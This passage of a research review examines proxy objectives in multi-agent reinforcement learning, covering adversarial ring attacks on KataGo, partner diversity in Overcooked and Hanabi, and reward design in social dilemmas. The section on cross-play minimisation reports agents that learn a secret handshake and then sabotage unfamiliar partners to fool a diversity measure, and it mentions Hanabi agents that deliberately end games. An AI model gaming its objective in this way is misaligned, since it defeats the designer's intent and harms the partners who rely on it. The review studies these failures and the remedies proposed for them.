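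More search makes KataGo less vulnerable to the ring attack but does not remove the weakness. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues judge it much stronger than the best human players, KataGo without the passing rule lost 97.3 per cent of games to the attack. At ten million visits it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

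The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and human amateurs beat the adversary. The attack is also simple enough that one of the researchers, a Go expert, used it without computer help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with Czarnecki and colleagues' claim that games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises. The spinning-top model allows such upsets, so the cycle doesn't refute it outright. But the Go result shows that even a player far above human level can lose nearly every game to a particular opponent.

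### Self-play strength as a proxy

Calling this a proxy failure is an interpretation, since Wang and colleagues write about average and worst-case performance. If the designer wants play that no opponent can beat, KataGo's win rate in self-play is a proxy for low exploitability. Optimizing this proxy produced superhuman play against ordinary opponents, but the adversary's win rate shows that exploitability remained close to its maximum.

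It's less clear that optimising the proxy caused the weakness. The attack that beat the final network also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack that worked on that early version failed on both later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that versions from different stages of training have their own vulnerabilities. Self-play therefore replaced some weaknesses with others, and the results do not show whether KataGo became more exploitable overall. They do show that a large rise in playing strength did not protect it from an attack that took little compute.

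### Three defences in Go

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. After further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by attacking rings.

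Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, *iterated adversarial training*, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional design had caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

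| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

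Every defence failed against at least one new adversary. All the attacks in the table except the first used rings. In the first, the adversary led KataGo to give away two stones, then used the rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack took few resources, but each defended version remained vulnerable to variations that a human player would handle as easily as the original. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defended networks did not generalise between forms of the ring attack.

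### Whether a more diverse population would have helped

The transformer result makes the network design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that meets only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may explore too little and settle on a flawed way of judging whether a group of stones is safe. They name the lack of diversity in training as one of two main gaps, and suggest that PSRO might discover strategies like the ring attack and train agents to resist them. Wang and colleagues also say that populations and leagues may be more robust than self-play, but require more computation. Neither team tested this in Go.

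Collecting different strong programs would probably not have been enough. Players have used ring attacks against several separately developed programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Without retraining, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but striking for a player that loses to amateurs. The programs have correlated errors, so a population of them might have varied openings and styles, yet its members might all fail to punish a badly judged ring.

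The nine rounds of adversarial training come closer to what PSRO does. KataGo's training data included games from all the earlier rounds, and the final version beat every earlier adversary but still lost to new ones. The population was narrow, because Tseng and colleagues trained each adversary from the previous one and every adversary attacked rings. Finding attacks was also the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The experiment shows that nine closely related opponents were too few, but not whether many varied ones would be enough.

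AlphaStar's main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents during training, as Wang and colleagues' adversary did with KataGo after training, so a league for Go might have found the ring attack. But this could depend on how the exploiters are initialized. AlphaStar reset its main exploiters to a network that imitates people, while Wang and colleagues started from a random network, partly to encourage exploration. As far as they know, nobody had used the attack against KataGo before, despite years of play by enthusiasts and professionals. Exploiters that start by imitating people might therefore have missed it too.

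## Self-play score as a proxy for cooperating with strangers

Wang and colleagues discovered KataGo's weakness by training an opponent to find it. In a cooperative game, an agent trained through self-play can fail even with an ordinary partner who is trying to help.

Suppose two players each choose left or right without communicating. Both get 1 point if their choices match and 0 if they don't. A team trained by self-play settles on one option, say left, and scores 1.0. Always choosing left is a *convention*, an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. A second team, trained separately, is equally likely to settle on left or right, so the expected score in *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs, is 0.5.

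By the test used earlier, the drop from 1.0 to 0.5 is not a proxy failure. When strangers are equally likely to choose either option, every strategy averages 0.5 with them, so training for strangers would not help. But suppose the players choose ten times in a row and see each other's choices after each round. An agent that always chooses left scores 10 with its own copy and averages 5 with strangers who each stick to one option. An agent that starts with left and then copies its partner's last choice also scores 10 with its own copy, but it averages 9.5 with those strangers because it can fail to match them only in the first round. Training with strangers would favor the second agent, while self-play scores both the same.

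Self-play can also give a higher score to the agent that cooperates worse with strangers. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play training settles on one of the nine, so the agent scores 1 with itself but averages only 1/9, or about 0.11, with an independently trained partner. Two strangers who both pull the tenth lever get 0.9, but self-play training never settles on that lever because its self-play score is 0.1 lower.

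### Overcooked with human partners

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why self-play's success in competitive games need not carry over to cooperative ones. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that has planned for the worst. In one of their examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In the matching cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points, but both players get 1 because the human doesn't make the move the agent was counting on.

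Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. The researchers trained agents for five kitchen layouts in three main ways. Some agents trained by self-play. Others used population-based training, in which agents train in pairs and copies of the best replace the worst. The rest trained alongside a model that imitated recordings of people playing together.

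The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with a second imitation model kept for testing. Each of sixty people then played all five layouts with one kind of agent. Agents trained with the human model scored highest in three layouts and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitation model could not do.

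Some of those habits were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one, so an agent would wait there for a soup while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually moved in only one direction during each part of the task and kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way.

Population-based training did no better than self-play here, although it exposed each agent to several partners. The population loses variety each time a copy of a stronger agent replaces a weaker one, and agents that train together for a shared reward have an incentive to adopt the same convention. The population may therefore end up much like a single self-play team.

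### Hanabi and Other-Play

Hanabi is a card game that depends heavily on conventions. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colour or rank, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. The maximum score is 25 points, and three mistakes end the game.

Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, shuffles the colour labels separately for each agent in each training game. A private code such as "a blue hint means discard your first card" then stops working, because the partner may see blue as red. In effect, each agent trains with a population of relabelled copies of its partner.

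The study trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and network design, and paired every agent with the others trained by the same method. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
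| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a designer who looked only at them could not tell which agents work with unfamiliar partners. The prediction task alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone did, without adding any variety of partners. Hu and colleagues attribute the task's effect to agents relying more on what the hints literally mean.

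Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They made three mistakes in 45 per cent of games with the first and 85 per cent with the second. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent's team did better on 15 of the 20 decks.

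Hu and colleagues call cross-play a proxy for playing with people, but their own results show that it can be a loose one. The self-play agent that did badly with people averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Hu and colleagues also trained two populations of four agents each. Pairs from different populations scored about 20, even though each population had its own colour code, because the agents seldom used colour hints. The researchers expected people to find these codes hard to follow. Agents trained by the same method can share habits that strangers lack, and cross-play between them then overstates how well they will do with other partners.

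Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns suitable relabellings from the game, and applying them improved cross-play in all the groups of Hanabi agents it tested. Relabelling colours doesn't prevent every private code, though. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### What past checkpoints add

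In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) aimed to build a varied set of partners without studying people first, using a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They first trained 32 self-play agents separately, varying only the random seed, and saved three versions of each: one from the start of training, one from when it reached half its final reward, and the finished agent. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 versions, which were frozen so that only the new agent could adapt.

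The seeds and the saved versions, or checkpoints, add different kinds of variety. Separate seeds can lead to separate conventions, such as passing on the left or on the right. Checkpoints add partners that are slow, clumsy or idle. Strouse and colleagues measured how much each contributed in Overcooked, and also tried giving the 32 agents different network designs. The table gives average deliveries per game with partners the new agent had not trained with.

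| New partner | Seeds only | Seeds and network designs | Seeds and checkpoints | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Varied self-play agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

Including checkpoints among the training partners more than doubled the score with the imitation model. The gain with untrained agents is less surprising, since the training partners included other untrained agents. Varying the network design helped only when there were no checkpoints, so another source of variety doesn't always help.

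In a study with 114 people, those paired with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than those paired with an agent trained through self-play, within a population of 32 agents, or with a human model. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. Removing the checkpoints again lowered the score significantly. One likely reason is that people stood still much of the time, as weaker partners often do and fully trained self-play partners rarely do.

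Fictitious Co-Play used no human data and still beat training with a human model, which suggests that exposure to more situations can account for much of the benefit of training with a human model. Carroll and colleagues had considered that their own human model might have helped because its erratic play provided this exposure, and not because it resembled people, but they thought this unlikely.

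All 96 partners still trained for the same reward, so they can all miss strategies that people use, and adding more seeds won't fix this. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomatoes are further away than onions. Self-play partners learn to make only onion soup, because tomato soup takes extra moves. A person who dislikes onions may prefer tomato soup anyway, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils that person's plan. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) describes a remedy in which each partner trains with its own randomly chosen hidden reward on top of the game's. Varying the proxy in this way produces varied strategies that a single reward would have removed.

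### Rewarding diversity directly

Random seeds may all lead to the same convention, so several methods pay agents to differ. Maximum entropy population-based training rewards the entropy of the population's average policy, π̄. On top of the game's reward, an agent that takes action a in state s receives a bonus of

−α log π̄(a | s),

where α sets the bonus's weight. Rare actions earn more. With natural logarithms, an action that the population takes half the time earns 0.69α, and one that it takes a tenth of the time earns 2.3α.

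Agents can act differently and still follow the same convention. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) give the example of two cooks who each divide the work with a partner the same way but walk different routes. Either cook could replace the other without affecting the partner, yet a measure based on actions counts them as different. Sarkar and colleagues call such measures a proxy for diversity that is easy to trick.

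They instead define two conventions as different if agents who follow them do badly together. *Cross-play minimisation* trains a new agent to maximise

score with its own copy − α × score with the most compatible earlier agent.

In the matching game, suppose the first agent always chooses left and α is 1. A second agent gets 1 − 1 = 0 if it also chooses left and 1 − 0 = 1 if it chooses right. Changes that don't affect the score earn nothing, which fixes the problem with walking routes.

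### How agents learn to sabotage outsiders

The new objective has a flaw of its own. A low score with earlier agents can come from an incompatible convention, or from an agent that ruins the game on purpose whenever it meets an outsider. The second can develop as follows:

1. Training rewards the new agent for doing well with its copy and badly with earlier agents. To do both with the same convention, it has to tell them apart.
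2. It learns a *handshake*, an early move that only its copy answers correctly. In Overcooked, an agent might put a plate in an odd place. Its copy picks up the plate, while an outsider carries on fetching onions.
3. If the handshake succeeds, the agent plays normally and earns nearly the full self-play score.
4. If it fails, the agent stops working or spoils the game. This costs nothing in self-play, where the handshake never fails.
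5. The diversity score rises, although both agents may divide up the kitchen work in the same way.

In the ten-round matching game, the objective can't distinguish a saboteur from an honest agent. Suppose each player can begin by tapping the table, in view of the other. The first agent never taps and always chooses left. A saboteur taps, then chooses left if its partner also tapped and right if not. It scores 10 with its own copy and 0 with the first agent. An honest agent that always chooses right gets the same two scores. Only the honest agent prepares a trainee for a stranger who prefers right, because a trainee paired with the saboteur mainly learns to tap the table.

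Sarkar and colleagues describe such agents as having fooled the diversity measure, which is close to calling this a proxy failure. Other researchers saw the same behaviour in Hanabi, where agents deliberately played bad cards to end the game quickly. This failure is harder to spot than a lack of variety because the population looks more diverse by the measure used in training.

### Mixed-play and its cost

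Sarkar and colleagues' remedy is *mixed-play*. In some training games, each player's actions come at random from self-play or cross-play until an unannounced moment. From then on, the agent plays with a copy of itself and earns reward for doing well. The agent can therefore no longer infer from a failed handshake that its partner is an outsider, and if it responds with sabotage, it loses reward it could still have earned. The full method, CoMeDi, adds the mixed-play score to the objective with weight β.

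Different weights were tested in Balance Beam, a game in which two players move along a line of five positions and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first agent trained scored 1.37 with a scripted partner that leaned right but only 0.38 with one that leaned left, so a useful second agent would work well with the left-leaning partner.

| Mixed-play weight β | Score with own copy | Score with first agent | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with left-leaning partner |
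|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

The gap between the first two scores is largest without mixed-play, at 2.01, so by this standard the second agent differs most from the first. It is also the worst of the four with the left-leaning partner, but it still does far better than the first agent does. The sabotage therefore reduced the benefit of diversity but did not eliminate it.

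Too much mixed-play weakens the pressure to differ. At β = 1, the second agent moved exactly as the first did in 24 per cent of their games together. The best value of β depends on the game and needs tuning. Sarkar and colleagues used 1 for Overcooked.

Mixed-play also takes extra data, because it adds games to those already needed for cross-play minimisation. Cross-play minimisation tests each new agent with every earlier one, which means 28 pairings for a population of eight and 120 for a population of sixteen. Loo and colleagues propose learning a model of the environment and simulating the games instead. The model can start a self-play game from any situation that arises in cross-play, which serves the same purpose as mixed-play. They report that the amount of real play then grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and that the resulting populations are similarly diverse.

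A test with 25 people suggests that mixed-play is worth using despite its drawbacks. In Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen, people scored an average of 3.68 with an agent trained on a CoMeDi population and 2.48 with one trained on a population that used cross-play minimisation alone. They averaged 2.24 with an agent whose training population was rewarded for taking different actions, 2.08 with a plain self-play agent, and 3.25 with an expert human.

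Sarkar and colleagues also found that 20 of the 25 people most often followed the first of the population's eight conventions, the one that plain self-play had found. The agent trained by self-play alone still had the lowest score, because nobody followed a single convention throughout. An agent that knew the most popular convention therefore also had to cope when people departed from it.

### How many different partners an agent needs

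A larger population usually means both more partners and more kinds of partner. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, separated the two. Their system, PopGen, uses a language model to describe different ways of playing a game, such as only carrying onions to the pot, and then to write a program for each. In Overcooked, they always trained agents with eight partners but varied the number of distinct behaviours among them (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8), filling the remaining places with copies. They repeated each condition five times and tested the agents with separately designed scripted partners.

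With one or two behaviours, every trained agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner rose sharply, to as much as 39. Adding the fourth behaviour raised the average score across partners by 34 per cent, and further behaviours added little. The number of distinct behaviours mattered even though the number of partners stayed at eight.

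Teiletche and colleagues also examined why other methods failed with their test partners. In their version of Fictitious Co-Play, most of the population fetched onions, so the trained agent never learned to put onions in the pot. When it was paired with a partner that relied on it to do so, the team scored nothing. This doesn't contradict Strouse and colleagues' good results with people, because people, unlike a scripted partner limited to one job, can change roles.

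The comparison between methods is less conclusive than the experiment on copies. In Overcooked, PopGen's average score with its worst partner was 31.2, against 11.2 for CoMeDi, but PopGen's standard deviation across five runs was 44.6. In a game where two agents must agree on a meeting place, the two methods' worst-case scores were almost equal, at 1.41 and 1.40. The differences among the test partners were also the high-level kind that PopGen is designed to produce, and Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test PopGen with people.

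PopGen measures diversity by how far apart its written descriptions of partners lie in a language model's representation of meaning. This proxy is also easy to inflate, since nonsense descriptions would count as very diverse. The system therefore generates extra descriptions and has the language model keep the best ones. It then has to turn them into partners that behave as described. When Teiletche and colleagues trained partners on reward functions written by the language model, the partners matched their descriptions in 43 per cent of checks, compared with 66 per cent for partners written directly as programs. A partner can earn a high reward without behaving as intended, so proxy failure can also occur while a designer is building the diverse population.

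### When rotating teammates made no clear difference

Training with diverse partners can only help if agents trained with familiar partners do worse with unfamiliar ones. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) studied teams of two observers, which spot moving targets, and two drones, which chase them. In the baseline, each agent trained its own network alongside the same three teammates. In the alternative, each role had three policies trained by different learning algorithms, and each training game used one of them, chosen at random. LeRoy and Kolb then replaced one team member with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm.

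| Training | Average reward with usual teammates | Average reward with the new teammate | Standard deviation with the new teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same teammates | 125 | 129 | 154 |
| Rotating teammates | 153 | 175 | 180 |

Rotation gave a 35 per cent higher average with the new teammate, but LeRoy and Kolb judged the difference not statistically significant given the large spread. Rotation also took three times as much total training, because each role had three policies to train. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the baseline had learned the game and not just how to play with its teammates.

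The data don't show that the two methods are equally good. If the standard deviations describe single games, a study would need about 216 games per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The comparison within the first row is more informative. The baseline did no worse with a new teammate than with its usual ones, so in this environment diversity had no drop in performance to prevent. Chasing targets may give agents little opportunity to develop private conventions. Different learning algorithms may also learn nearly the same behaviour, in which case rotating them adds little strategy diversity.

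LeRoy and Kolb suggest another explanation, that the baseline's teammates kept changing as they learned, which kept the agent from relying on any fixed habit. Changing teammates can't be enough in general, because the partners in Carroll and colleagues' population-based training also changed as they learned, and the resulting agents still did badly with people.

### Varied tasks instead of varied partners

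A convention such as "always use the top pot" only works in a kitchen that has a top pot. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many layouts might make it learn more general ways of cooperating, but they did not test this. *Cross-environment cooperation*, a method introduced in 2025, trains a single pair in self-play on a wide range of layouts. Its results are comparable to those of methods that vary the partners.

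This is probably because a fixed habit stops working when the kitchen keeps changing, so each agent has to respond to what its partner is doing. But varied layouts don't remove conventions that work in every kitchen. Two agents could learn to always pass each other on the left, and the problem would only appear when one of them collided with a partner who passes on the right.

This is a reason to vary both partners and environments. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines cross-environment training with a population of partners. In its user study, 73 people played short games of Overcooked on two layouts with agents from six methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and cross-environment cooperation alone. The paper reports that agents trained with the combined method coordinated better with people than the other agents did.

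## Individual reward as a proxy for the welfare of the group

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all agents receive the same reward, so whatever helps one helps the others. In a *mixed-motive* game, each agent receives its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. If the designer wants the group to do well, each agent's reward is a proxy for the group's welfare.

### A public-goods game

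Four players each hold 1 unit and decide whether to keep it or put it in a common pot. The game doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, the 4 units become 8 and each player ends with 2. If nobody contributes, each ends with 1. Each contributed unit becomes 2, of which the giver gets back only 0.5, so contributing lowers the giver's payoff by 0.5 and raises the group's total by 1.

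| Other players who contribute | Own reward for contributing | Own reward for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Agents trained on their own reward learn to keep their units, so the group's total is 4 when it could be 8. This is a proxy failure by the test used earlier, because the same agents would contribute if their reward were the group's total.

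Varied strategies don't help here, because keeping the unit in the public-goods game is better by 0.5 in every row of the table. An agent that trains with generous, mean and erratic partners learns to keep the unit, just as it would if it trained with copies of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a new opponent can change the best response, which is how a population can stop a learner from cycling.

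### Larger populations in four games

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of varied partners in four games, including the mixed-motive game HarvestPatch. Six players collect apples, which grow in patches and are worth 1 point each. A picked apple grows back with a probability of 2.5 per cent per step if at least three others remain in its patch, 0.5 per cent if two remain and 0.1 per cent if one remains. An empty patch stays empty, so a player who takes the last apple gains 1 point but deprives the whole group of any future apples from that patch.

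The other games were Overcooked, a two-against-two version of Capture the Flag, and Traffic Navigation, in which eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. In each game, the researchers trained populations of one to eight agents on a single level (a map or kitchen layout) and did not reward agents for differing from one another. They then scored agents on that same level in groups that combined two populations.

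They measured strategy diversity by *expected action variation*, the average difference between two agents' action probabilities across all pairs of agents and a set of situations that arise in play. For example, two agents that go left with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 differ by 0.1. The measure is 0 if all agents act alike and 1 if no two ever choose the same action.

| Game | Action variation, 8 agents | Score, 1 agent | Score, 2 agents | Score, 4 agents | Score, 8 agents |
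|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 0.49 | 192 | 191 | 187 | 184 |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.18 | 57 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Overcooked | 0.54 | 200 | 264 | 281 | 303 |
| Capture the Flag (Elo rating) | 0.44 | 751 | 936 | 1,042 | 1,123 |

Behavior varied more in larger populations in all four games, but agents played better only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In those two games, adding a second agent improved play the most, and each later doubling helped less. In HarvestPatch, action variation rose from 0 to 0.49 while the average reward stayed flat, as one would expect if the agents differed in everything except their incentive to overharvest.

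The experiment doesn't establish that explanation. Traffic Navigation, where the main difficulty is coordination, showed no gain either. HarvestPatch had only five runs per population size, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. McKee, Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that different actions sometimes lead to the same outcome, so a rise in action variation need not mean a wider range of strategies.

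Varying the environment had a more consistent effect. The researchers trained single agents by self-play on between 1 and 10,000 levels and tested them on 100 held-out levels. Average rewards on the held-out levels rose from 97 to 113 in HarvestPatch, from 6 to 59 in Traffic Navigation, from 0.4 to 274 in Overcooked and from 3 to 151 in Capture the Flag. The extra variety sometimes lowered scores on the training levels. In Overcooked, for example, they fell from 360 to 284.

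In HarvestPatch groups that mixed agents with different training, agents trained on one level earned the highest rewards when their partners had trained on 10,000 levels, and agents trained on 10,000 levels earned the lowest when their partners had trained on one. Perhaps broad training made agents more restrained and the narrowly trained agents took advantage of them, but the rewards alone can't confirm this.

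### Partners that respond

The argument against varied strategies assumed a single round. Over many rounds, a player's choice can affect what its partners do later, so its best response may depend on who they are. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that strategy diversity can produce cooperation in this setting without any change to the reward.

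The study used the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each pair played 100 rounds, and each learner learned only from its own reward. A learner played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner received no information about which kind of partner it had.

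Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that received a description of their partner at the start of each game. Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. Varied, unidentified partners force an agent to work out during the game whom it is facing and adapt.
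2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. A partner can make cooperation the agent's best reply while keeping the larger share of the reward for itself.
3. When two agents both try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

The agents were small sequence models, and larger systems such as language models may behave differently. The result also depends on repetition. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a long repeated game even when each player cares only about its own reward, but not in a single round of the public-goods game. The varied partners helped the learners reach the cooperative equilibrium.

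### Paying each agent for its own effect

A designer can instead change the proxy. A *difference reward* pays each agent for the effect of its own action on the group:

difference reward = group welfare with the agent's action − group welfare with a default action in its place.

The default may stand for the agent's absence. In the public-goods game, the group's total is 4 plus the number of contributors, so the reward is easy to calculate.

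| Reward signal | Contribute, if 3 others do | Keep, if 3 others contribute | Contribute, if no others do | Keep, if no others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group total | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Difference reward, default "keep" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference reward, default "contribute" | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With either default, contributing now yields a reward 1 higher than keeping does. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so if the agent changes its action, its difference reward and the group's welfare change by the same amount. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a reward *factored* if the whole system benefits whenever the reward rises.

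The group total is also factored and is simpler to use, but it makes learning harder as the group grows. Suppose 100 players play the same game and each contributes with a probability of one half. One player's choice still changes the total by 1, but the other players' choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 5. A good result is therefore little evidence that the player's own action helped. In this game, the difference reward removes the noise completely because the other players' contributions cancel out.

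Tumer and Wolpert tested this in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. Each of 100 agents decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, with the aim of making the devices' errors cancel. Agents rewarded with the group's score struggled to learn. Agents did best with a difference reward that compares an agent's action with its average action. As the number of devices grew to 1,000, its advantage over a simple search grew to as much as a factor of twenty.

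To compute difference rewards, the designer must measure the group's welfare and know what it would have been had one agent acted differently. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) points out that using a simulator requires an extra simulation for each agent. That paper instead trains a central network, which receives every agent's action, to estimate the difference one agent's action makes. The estimate may be wrong, so it becomes another proxy that training could exploit.

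Choosing the default action also requires some knowledge of the task, since a default that is harmless in one game may be disruptive in another. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes selecting the default from the agent's past experience. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to collaborating agents whose actions are tokens or turns, by subtracting the reward the team would have earned without the agent. The paper proves that this subtraction doesn't bias training if the subtracted reward is independent of the agent's actions in the current attempt.

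Even with perfect information, difference rewards can leave agents stuck in a poor equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a hunter who switches from hare to stag alone lowers the group's total and therefore the hunter's own difference reward. The measure of group welfare may also leave out some of the people affected. If sellers like those in *Moloch's Bargain* received difference rewards based on their total sales, they would still have no reason to avoid misleading customers.

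### Agents with different motives

Another way to change the proxy is to make agents care about each other's rewards. They needn't all care equally, which makes this a case of proxy diversity. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) tried it in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, using a concept from psychology called *social value orientation*. Each agent has a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others, expressed as an angle. The actual angle is

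θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and the agent maximises

own reward − w × |target angle − θ|,

where w is the weight of the social motive. A target of 0° means the agent wants all the reward for itself, 45° means it wants equal shares, and 90° means it wants everything to go to the others.

In the public-goods game, adding altruists can move a group out of a bad equilibrium. Let w be 0.1 per degree, and give all four players a target of 45°. If the others contribute, a player scores 2 for contributing and 1.1 for keeping, so full contribution is stable. If the others keep their units, the player scores 1 for keeping and −2.2 for contributing, so zero contribution is also stable. But if two of the players are altruists, with targets of 90°, they always contribute at this weight. Each of the other two then does better by contributing, even if the other one keeps (0.93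 against 0.87).

McKee, Gemp and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in an earlier version of HarvestPatch and in Cleanup, where apples grow only if players leave the orchard to clean a river, which earns them nothing. The agents played in groups of five. In *uniform* populations, every agent had the same target, and in *mixed* populations, targets varied around a mean with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°. The table gives the average total reward, excluding the social term.

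| Mean target | HarvestPatch, uniform | HarvestPatch, mixed | Cleanup, uniform | Cleanup, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | – | −10 | – |
| 15° | – | 553 | – | 0 |
| 30° | – | 659 | – | 2 |
| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 60° | – | 861 | – | 319 |
| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

Uniform altruists had the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, and mixed populations with a mean of 75° had the highest in Cleanup. But the altruists' rewards were divided very unequally. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards and 0 means that one agent gets everything, they scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 for the 75° mixtures. Even when every agent wants the others to have the reward, some agents have to collect it, so most of the altruists worked for the group while a few specialised in taking the apples.

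Mixed populations had significantly higher median rewards than uniform ones in both games, and McKee, Gemp and colleagues conclude that mixed populations learn more general policies. But the design doesn't separate the effect of varied motives from the effect of their average strength. The two kinds of population share only one mean, 45°, where the differences between them are small compared with the spread between runs. The study had no uniform population at 75°. Among the mixed populations, wider variation was associated with slightly higher median rewards in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

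Mixed motives make agents behave more differently from one another. When McKee, Leibo and colleagues gave four HarvestPatch agents targets of 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, action variation was 0.37, compared with 0.30 when all four had a target of 45° or no social motive. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) extended the finding to several kinds of dilemma in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They also trained agents to respond to these varied partners, which improved play with new partners in some situations but not all.

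### Evolved motives and the choice of partners

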